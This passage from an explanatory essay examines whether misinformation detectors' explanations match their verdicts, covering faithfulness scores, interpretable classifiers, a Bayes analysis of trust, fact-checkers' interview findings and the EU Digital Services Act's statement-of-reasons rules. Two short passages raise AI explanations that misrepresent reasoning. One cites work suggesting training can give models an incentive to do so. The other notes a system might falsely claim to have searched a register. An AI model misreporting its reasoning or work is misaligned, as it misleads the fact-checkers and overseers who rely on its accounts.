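If the three strongest steps alone keep the probability at 0.90, the multiplier is 1. If the probability falls to 0.45, the multiplier rises to 1.69. The formula therefore favours explanations that need more than their three strongest steps. Wang and colleagues intended it to discourage redundant steps, which is sensible but is a different aim from making the explanation match the verdict.

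A separate score compares the three models' explanations of the same claim. It is meant to favour kinds of checks, such as examining the source, that contribute to the verdict and recur across the explanations.

The scores showed that even in explanations with a correct verdict, about 43% of the steps lowered the probability of that verdict. Longer reasoning could also do harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote many more steps than models without special training in reasoning, and it labeled more items fake. It rejected a genuine article about coral bleaching partly because the phrase "very very severe" seemed informal.

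The table shows the accuracy of the largest of the three small models, which has 4 billion parameters, after different kinds of training.

| Training material | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 selected explanations | 67.98% | 87.11% | 92.28% | 85.03% |
| 598,000 explanations chosen only for a correct verdict | 63.85% | 77.58% | 84.12% | 77.72% |
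| 316,000 labels without explanations | 50.45% | 40.46% | 77.25% | 65.11% |

Using only selected explanations improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over using every explanation with a correct verdict. The abstract reports a larger accuracy improvement of about 22.97%. This appears to be the three small models' average gain over untrained versions told to reason step by step, and it mixes accuracy with F1 scores.

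The comparison with a model trained only on labels is less informative. That model scored 40% on PolitiFact++, where always answering "real" would score 67%, so it learned very little. The experiment doesn't show that a detector needs explanations to be accurate, because a properly trained ordinary classifier might do much better.

It also doesn't show that the trained detectors' explanations are faithful. The contributions seem to come from the small model before its training, as it reads explanations written by larger models. Wang and colleagues report no deletion test on the explanations that the trained detectors write. Instead, they had Qwen3-235B, one of the models that wrote the training explanations, rate how misleading, informative and readable those explanations were.

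The trained detector correctly classified the coral article as real, but its explanation wrongly dated the statistics and quotations to 2016 and 2017. The article mentions 2017 as the year of an earlier record, and the bleaching event it describes began much later.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) targets the model's own behaviour more directly. It uses reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model during training for explanations that mention the factors that influenced its decision and omit those that did not. These factors may change as the model learns, so researchers have to keep measuring them during training and can't prepare the correct explanations in advance. To apply this method to a misinformation detector, researchers could change the outlet's name and reward the explanation for mentioning the name only when it affected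 the verdict. The detector would still get no reward for mentioning a cue that nobody tested.

### Linear models and their imitations

A linear model offers the strongest guarantee that the explanation matches the verdict, because its weights fully describe its rule, as they do for the invented four-word detector. But the rule can be worthless as a test of truth. For example, Verma found from the ISOT classifier's weights that it relied on newswire habits.

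A complete explanation can also be too long for a reader. If an interface shows only the largest weights, the explanation is no longer guaranteed to match the verdict, because the smaller weights still affect the verdict.

Developers can use fewer features and give them clearer meanings. Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues, in *Verifiable by construction* (2025), use measurements such as sentiment, readability, punctuation and the credibility of the sources an article mentions. Their system records the passages each measurement is based on. An expert then adds or removes features while checking how well the features separate real articles from fake ones.

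The title overstates what the design can do. The classifier is a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the labels, so the effect of one feature depends on the others and no single weight describes it. After the verdict, the system estimates the features' contributions with SHAP, and a language model turns the largest ones into prose. Shupta and colleagues tell the language model not to add outside information, but this doesn't guarantee that it won't. A user can check that a quoted passage is in the article, but not that it affected the verdict as much as the explanation suggests.

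Choosing features by how well they separate the labels can also favor shortcuts, because a shortcut can separate the labels very well. Shupta and colleagues report that their procedure raised a measure of separation on LIAR from 0.19 to 0.31, but a higher score doesn't rule out shortcuts. An expert looking at a chart of ISOT articles might keep a measure of quoted speech because it divides them neatly, even though it mainly identifies Reuters articles.

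### Is some accuracy worth giving up?

Select-then-predict systems often lose accuracy because the predictor can't use the words the selector leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled results for three such systems. Compared with networks that read the full text, the systems made 13% to 22% more errors on a collection of film reviews and 33% to 199% more on the four news topics. An increase of 199% would turn 10 errors into about 30. Not all the comparisons used the same networks, and two of the other comparisons showed no loss.

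Fact-checkers with explicit steps have done better. The table compares them with opaque systems using the same evidence.

| System | Test | Its score | Opaque system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | FEVER, accuracy | 79.25% | 75.96% (CorefBERT) |
| ProgramFC | Claims needing two articles, macro F1 | 75.65 | 77.22 (DeBERTa) |
| ProgramFC | Claims needing four articles, macro F1 | 66.75 | 58.08 (FLAN-T5 alone) |

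ProgramFC's advantage over FLAN-T5 grew as the claims became more complex, which suggests that dividing a hard question into easier ones helped. But when the systems had no evidence, a language model that reasoned freely did better than ProgramFC on some sets of claims.

These systems are from 2021 and 2023, and a current language model may gain less from an imposed structure. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that CAAFC, running on a model with 27 billion parameters, outperformed larger models including GPT-5.2 on several datasets. They ran tests both on the full datasets and after removing items where all three of their language models disagreed with the label. Removing those items favours a system built on one of the three models.

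Whether a linear model is less accurate than a more complex one depends on the test. Verma's best simple classifier was less than one point of F1 behind DistilBERT on ISOT's ordinary test, and it did much better than DistilBERT on new subjects. These results are a reason not to assume that complexity helps, though neither model had learned to check facts.

Supporters of built-in interpretability would accept a small loss of accuracy if people could then catch more mistakes. Suppose an opaque detector makes 5 errors per 100 verdicts and users notice one in five of them, so they accept 4 wrong verdicts. An interpretable detector makes 7 errors, but users notice three in five and accept only 2.8. The interpretable detector is better overall unless its explanations also make users reject more than one extra correct verdict per 100. That result depends on users noticing more errors, and the experiments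 on highlights and written explanations give little reason to assume they will.

The opposing view is that developers can keep the most accurate detector and test its explanations. The best support for this is Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' explanations helped observers predict the models' decisions. But Mayne and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that explanations may be less faithful on subjects where training gives models an incentive to misrepresent their reasoning, such as ethical questions. Political claims could be another such subject, so a good average score on medical records would not be enough to approve explanations of political verdicts.

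Testing is necessary under either view. A developer can change the website's name to look for a hidden decision in a selector, or remove the word "mistakenly" to see whether a proof changes. For claims that need evidence, the published comparisons offer little evidence that explicit steps must make a detector much less accurate. Explicit steps also give readers something to check, since anyone can look up who directed *Interstellar* without knowing how the language model found its answer.

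## How much should a convincing explanation raise trust in a verdict?

A convincing explanation should raise trust in a verdict only to the extent that the detector produces convincing explanations less often when it is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large the increase should be.

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 750 are right and 250 wrong. A reader finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right verdicts (675) and 80% of the wrong ones (200). Of the 875 verdicts with a convincing explanation, 675 are right, or 77%. The reader could have been 75% confident in any verdict before reading its explanation, so a convincing explanation raises that confidence by about two percentage points. If the reader found the explanation convincing for only 30% of the wrong verdicts (75), then 675 of the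 750 verdicts with a convincing explanation would be right, or 90%.

The general formula is:

chance that the verdict is right = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

Here a is the detector's accuracy, r is the share of right verdicts with a convincing explanation, and w is the share of wrong verdicts with one. For a given accuracy, how much a convincing explanation should change the reader's trust depends only on the ratio of r to w. If r and w are equal, the explanation should not change that trust, however persuasive it is.

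An unconvincing explanation can be more informative than a convincing one. In the first example, 75 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones have unconvincing explanations, so an unconvincing explanation lowers the chance that the verdict is right from 75% to 60%. In the second, 75 right verdicts and 175 wrong ones have them, so the chance falls to 30%.

Improving the writing can therefore make explanations less useful. Suppose the second detector's developers use a language model to polish every explanation, and readers now find 98% of the explanations for right verdicts convincing, along with 80% of those for wrong verdicts. A verdict with a convincing explanation then has a 79% chance of being right, down from 90%. Ratings of readability and logic, like those Kong and colleagues collected for REFLEX, could still rise.

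These rates are invented, but experiments give a rough idea of real ones. In Si and colleagues' study, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. If they accepted verdicts because the explanations convinced them, a convincing explanation should have raised trust from 78% to about 83%. This is only approximate, because some readers will have accepted verdicts based on what they already knew.

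The starting accuracy matters as well. The table uses the same two kinds of explanation with detectors of different accuracy.

| Detector's accuracy | Chance of a right verdict if 80% of wrong verdicts have a convincing explanation | Chance if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 75% |
| 75% | 77% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% |

This calculation has to use the detector's accuracy on the kind of item the reader is judging. Verma's classifiers scored above 99% on ISOT and close to chance on the political statements in LIAR. A reader who used the ISOT figure to judge a politician's statement would trust the verdict far too much, even if the explanation were good.

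### Explanations that a reader can check

Making explanations more faithful does not necessarily make convincing ones less common among wrong verdicts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two ways a faithful explanation can fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A system can make a mistake for a reason that looks credible. For example, it might call a film review positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. A system can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices this may reject a correct answer.

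Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. When an AI system reports only that a route to the exit exists, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many computer science problems also have solutions that may take a very long time to find but are quick to check.

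Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people check the system's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

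The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they counted written explanations for logic questions as impossible to verify, but participants in a later study by Cohen and colleagues did best on such questions when given written explanations.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. Suppose the invented four-word detector labels a post "fake" because it contains the word "shocking". The post claims that a senator voted against a flood-relief bill. A separate program then finds the official voting record, which shows that the senator voted in favour, and puts a link to it next to the verdict. The detector never received that record, so the record is not a faithful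 explanation of the verdict. But it gives a reader who opens the link a much better reason to reject the claim than the word "shocking" does.

A reader who trusts a verdict because of a voting record has learned nothing about the detector's next verdict. It would be a mistake to extend that trust to the same detector's label on a post about a vaccine.

The Bayes calculation can also account for checking the explanation. In the first example, 80% of wrong verdicts had a convincing explanation. If a check exposes nine out of ten of these explanations and never rejects a good one, only 8% of wrong verdicts pass, and a verdict that passes has a 97% chance of being right.

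### When checking fails

A reader can check every source in an explanation and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested whether a supplement prevents colds, and seven found no effect. A system that labels the claim "true" can quote the three favourable studies, and one that labels it "false" can quote three of the others. A reader who opens the links will find the quotations accurate in both cases, so their accuracy should not raise trust in the verdict.

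Fok and Weld give the example of a system asked which of a maze's three exits is closest. Drawing a route to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the others are farther away. They suggest that the system would need to draw the shortest route to each. A misinformation detector would have to show the best evidence against its verdict, and preferably what it searched for, so that the reader could look for omissions. This takes the reader more effort, and Si and colleagues found that showing arguments for both sides made people less accurate when the system was right.

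Checking works best when one document can settle the claim, as with a vote, a date of birth or the wording of a speech. Checking can disprove some claims but not prove them. A single recording can disprove the claim that a minister never supported a tax, but no number of speeches on other subjects can prove it. The limitation is reversed in Fok and Weld's maze, where a valid route proves that a solution exists but a route that crosses a wall does not show that there is none.

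Many readers will also not check the explanation. Suppose one reader in ten follows the link in the earlier example, where checking exposes nine out of ten bad explanations. The verdicts that readers as a group find convincing would then be right 79% of the time, compared with 77% if nobody checked and 97% if everybody did. A link may even do harm if people who never open it take it as a sign of reliability. In Warren and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people were less likely to open all the evidence when they also had a written explanation.

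Developers can make a verdict easier to check. Fok and Weld expect that even a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would help, because a check has to be easy enough to do but doesn't have to be complete. For a news claim, this could mean showing the relevant sentence from a report, with its page number and the sentences before and after it, instead of linking to the whole document.

### Three uses with different requirements

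A reader deciding whether to share a story needs to know whether it is true, not how the detector works, and can always choose not to share it. Suppose the reader considers sharing a false story three times as bad as failing to share a true one. Sharing then makes sense only if the story has more than a 75% chance of being true. If the figures from the first example apply to "true" verdicts, a convincing explanation brings the chance to 77%, which is barely enough. A quick look at a primary source would be much more useful than the explanation.

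Readers who can't check a verdict have to rely on these probabilities, and they will sometimes be wrong even if they reason well. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by the reader's strategy rather than by whether each verdict turns out to be right, which nobody can know at the time. By this standard, following the system is appropriate when it is more likely to be right than the person is. A verdict with a 77% chance of being right would be sensible to follow for a reader who usually judges such stories correctly 60% of the time, but not for a specialist who is correct 90% of the time.

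Simple displays may suit ordinary readers but give them little to check. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested a detection tool with 344 people, who preferred simple, visual features. Explanations did not on their own increase trust or make the tool easier to use. They sometimes reduced agreement with the tool's verdicts, as the word heatmaps did in Mohseni and colleagues' study.

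Professional fact-checkers need to verify a verdict and show others how to verify it. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. The participants wanted explanations to cite specific evidence, preferably primary sources such as court documents, official data or original recordings. One American journalist said she would click through to every source to check that the AI system had described it correctly. Others wanted timestamps for the suspicious parts of a video so that they could show them to their readers.

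Participants also wanted to be able to repeat the work. A Polish fact-checker described publishing each step, down to the website, the database and the page, so that readers could follow it. Some avoided paid tools because their readers could not use them. Participants wanted an automated system to show which sources it had checked, what search terms it had used and why it had chosen the evidence.

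A percentage was not enough to explain the system's uncertainty. One participant asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said that a figure of 70% alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as that a report's author had often had papers retracted. Seven of the ten participants also wanted to know about the system's origins, especially its training data. This mattered particularly to people working in languages or accents that existing tools handled badly.

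The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation must describe how the system actually reached its verdict. Three of them wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on, even if these did not reflect the system's inner workings. The American journalist worried that a system might make up a description of its methods. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different parts of the explanation. A fact-checker can judge a court document without knowing why a neural network selected it. But if the system falsely reports that it searched a company register and found nothing, the fact-checker may skip that search. Developers can avoid this problem by having the software automatically record its searches and showing that record, instead of asking a language model to describe them.

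Human fact-checkers don't give a complete account of their work either. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study said their research could be chaotic, but their articles led the reader through it in a logical order. Some found it hard to say how they had reached a decision and referred to instinct. Fact-checkers' published explanations are useful mainly because other people can check the evidence.

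The interviews show what fact-checkers want, not what would make them more accurate. Written explanations did not improve the performance of the few journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study.

Faithfulness matters most to moderators and developers, who need to know how the detector will treat posts they have not yet seen. Suppose a detector flags every post that contains the words "vaccine microchip", including posts that debunk the rumour. When it flags a post that spreads the rumour, a language model explains the verdict by citing a health agency. The explanation is sound and easy to check, but it could lead a moderator to think that the detector compares claims with medical evidence and so won't flag the debunking posts.

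Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging and audits. In one of their examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung. The patient may still have cancer, but the developer has good reason to investigate. The developer of a misinformation detector would also need the deletion tests and the tests on unfamiliar publishers described earlier.

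### What the EU requires when a platform restricts a post

People whose posts a platform removes need reasons so that they can contest the decision. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to a "statement of reasons" from hosting services, which store content for their users. This applies when a host considers content illegal or contrary to its terms and conditions and therefore removes, blocks or demotes it, restricts payments, or suspends a service or an account.

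The list does not mention warning labels, so a platform that labels a post "false" without making it less visible may not have to give a statement. The Act also makes exceptions for deceptive high-volume commercial content, for users whose contact details the provider does not have, and for certain orders from authorities.

The statement must include at least:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
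- the facts and circumstances the provider relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative;
- where applicable, the use of automated means in taking the decision, and whether automated means detected the content;
- for content the provider considers illegal, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground;
- for a breach of the terms, the relevant term and why the content is incompatible with it;
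- the ways to seek redress.

The information must also be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and it must reasonably allow the user to seek redress.

A provider could apparently meet Article 17's requirement about automated means by stating that an automated system detected the post and decided to remove it. The article does not require the provider to name the system, give its error rate or list the words that influenced the decision.

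Article 17 does not mention faithfulness either, but it requires the provider to state the facts "relied on in taking the decision", so giving facts the provider did not rely on would seem to breach the rule. The provider must also explain why the content breaks a law or a term, but this is a duty to justify the decision, and the provider could meet it with a sound argument that played no part in the detector's verdict.

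The difference matters most when no person was involved in the decision. Suppose a detector removes a post about a diabetes treatment because of the word "cure". The statement identifies the platform's rule against false medical claims, explains that the treatment does not work, and discloses that the decision was automated. That justification may be correct, but if "relied on" in Article 17 refers to what influenced the automated decision, the statement is false, because the detector never assessed the treatment. If it refers to the facts and rule the provider uses to justify the decision, the statement may be complete. The wording is ambiguous, but on either reading Article 17 does not expressly require the provider to test whether the explanation matches the detector's behaviour.

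Other European rules come closer to requiring the actual reasoning. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that EU institutions must disclose "the reasoning followed by the institution" when they give reasons for their own acts. The General Data Protection Regulation refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union describes a case in which an Austrian court found that a credit-scoring company had failed to provide such information. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on the company's automated assessment. The case concerned credit rather than the removal of a post.

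The Digital Services Act relies more on rechecking the decision. Online platforms, except those run by micro and small companies, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. A reviewer can read the post about diabetes, consult the medical evidence and decide whether it broke the rule without knowing that the detector reacted to the word "cure". This can correct an individual mistake, but it won't reveal that the detector will repeat it.

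In practice, many statements give a reviewer or user little useful information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must send their statements to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the entries record whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements refer to a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law, and findings that the free-text explanations are often formulaic and machine-generated. In their view, platforms decide how much detail to give because the phrase "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" has no benchmark or official guidance.

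Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised the number to 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it. The public database also omits the restricted content and personal data, so a user may receive more information than the database shows. Even a detailed statement could be unfaithful. Brandes shows that a false record can pass every automatic check of its format, because checking whether it truthfully describes the decision requires information from outside the record.

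*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) quotes a separate provision of the Act that requires reporting "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. In the Bayes calculation, readers could use these figures as the starting probability that a verdict is right, but one figure for a whole platform might be a poor guide to its accuracy on vaccine claims. Readers would also need to know how often the platform's wrong verdicts come with convincing explanations, which the quoted provision does not cover.
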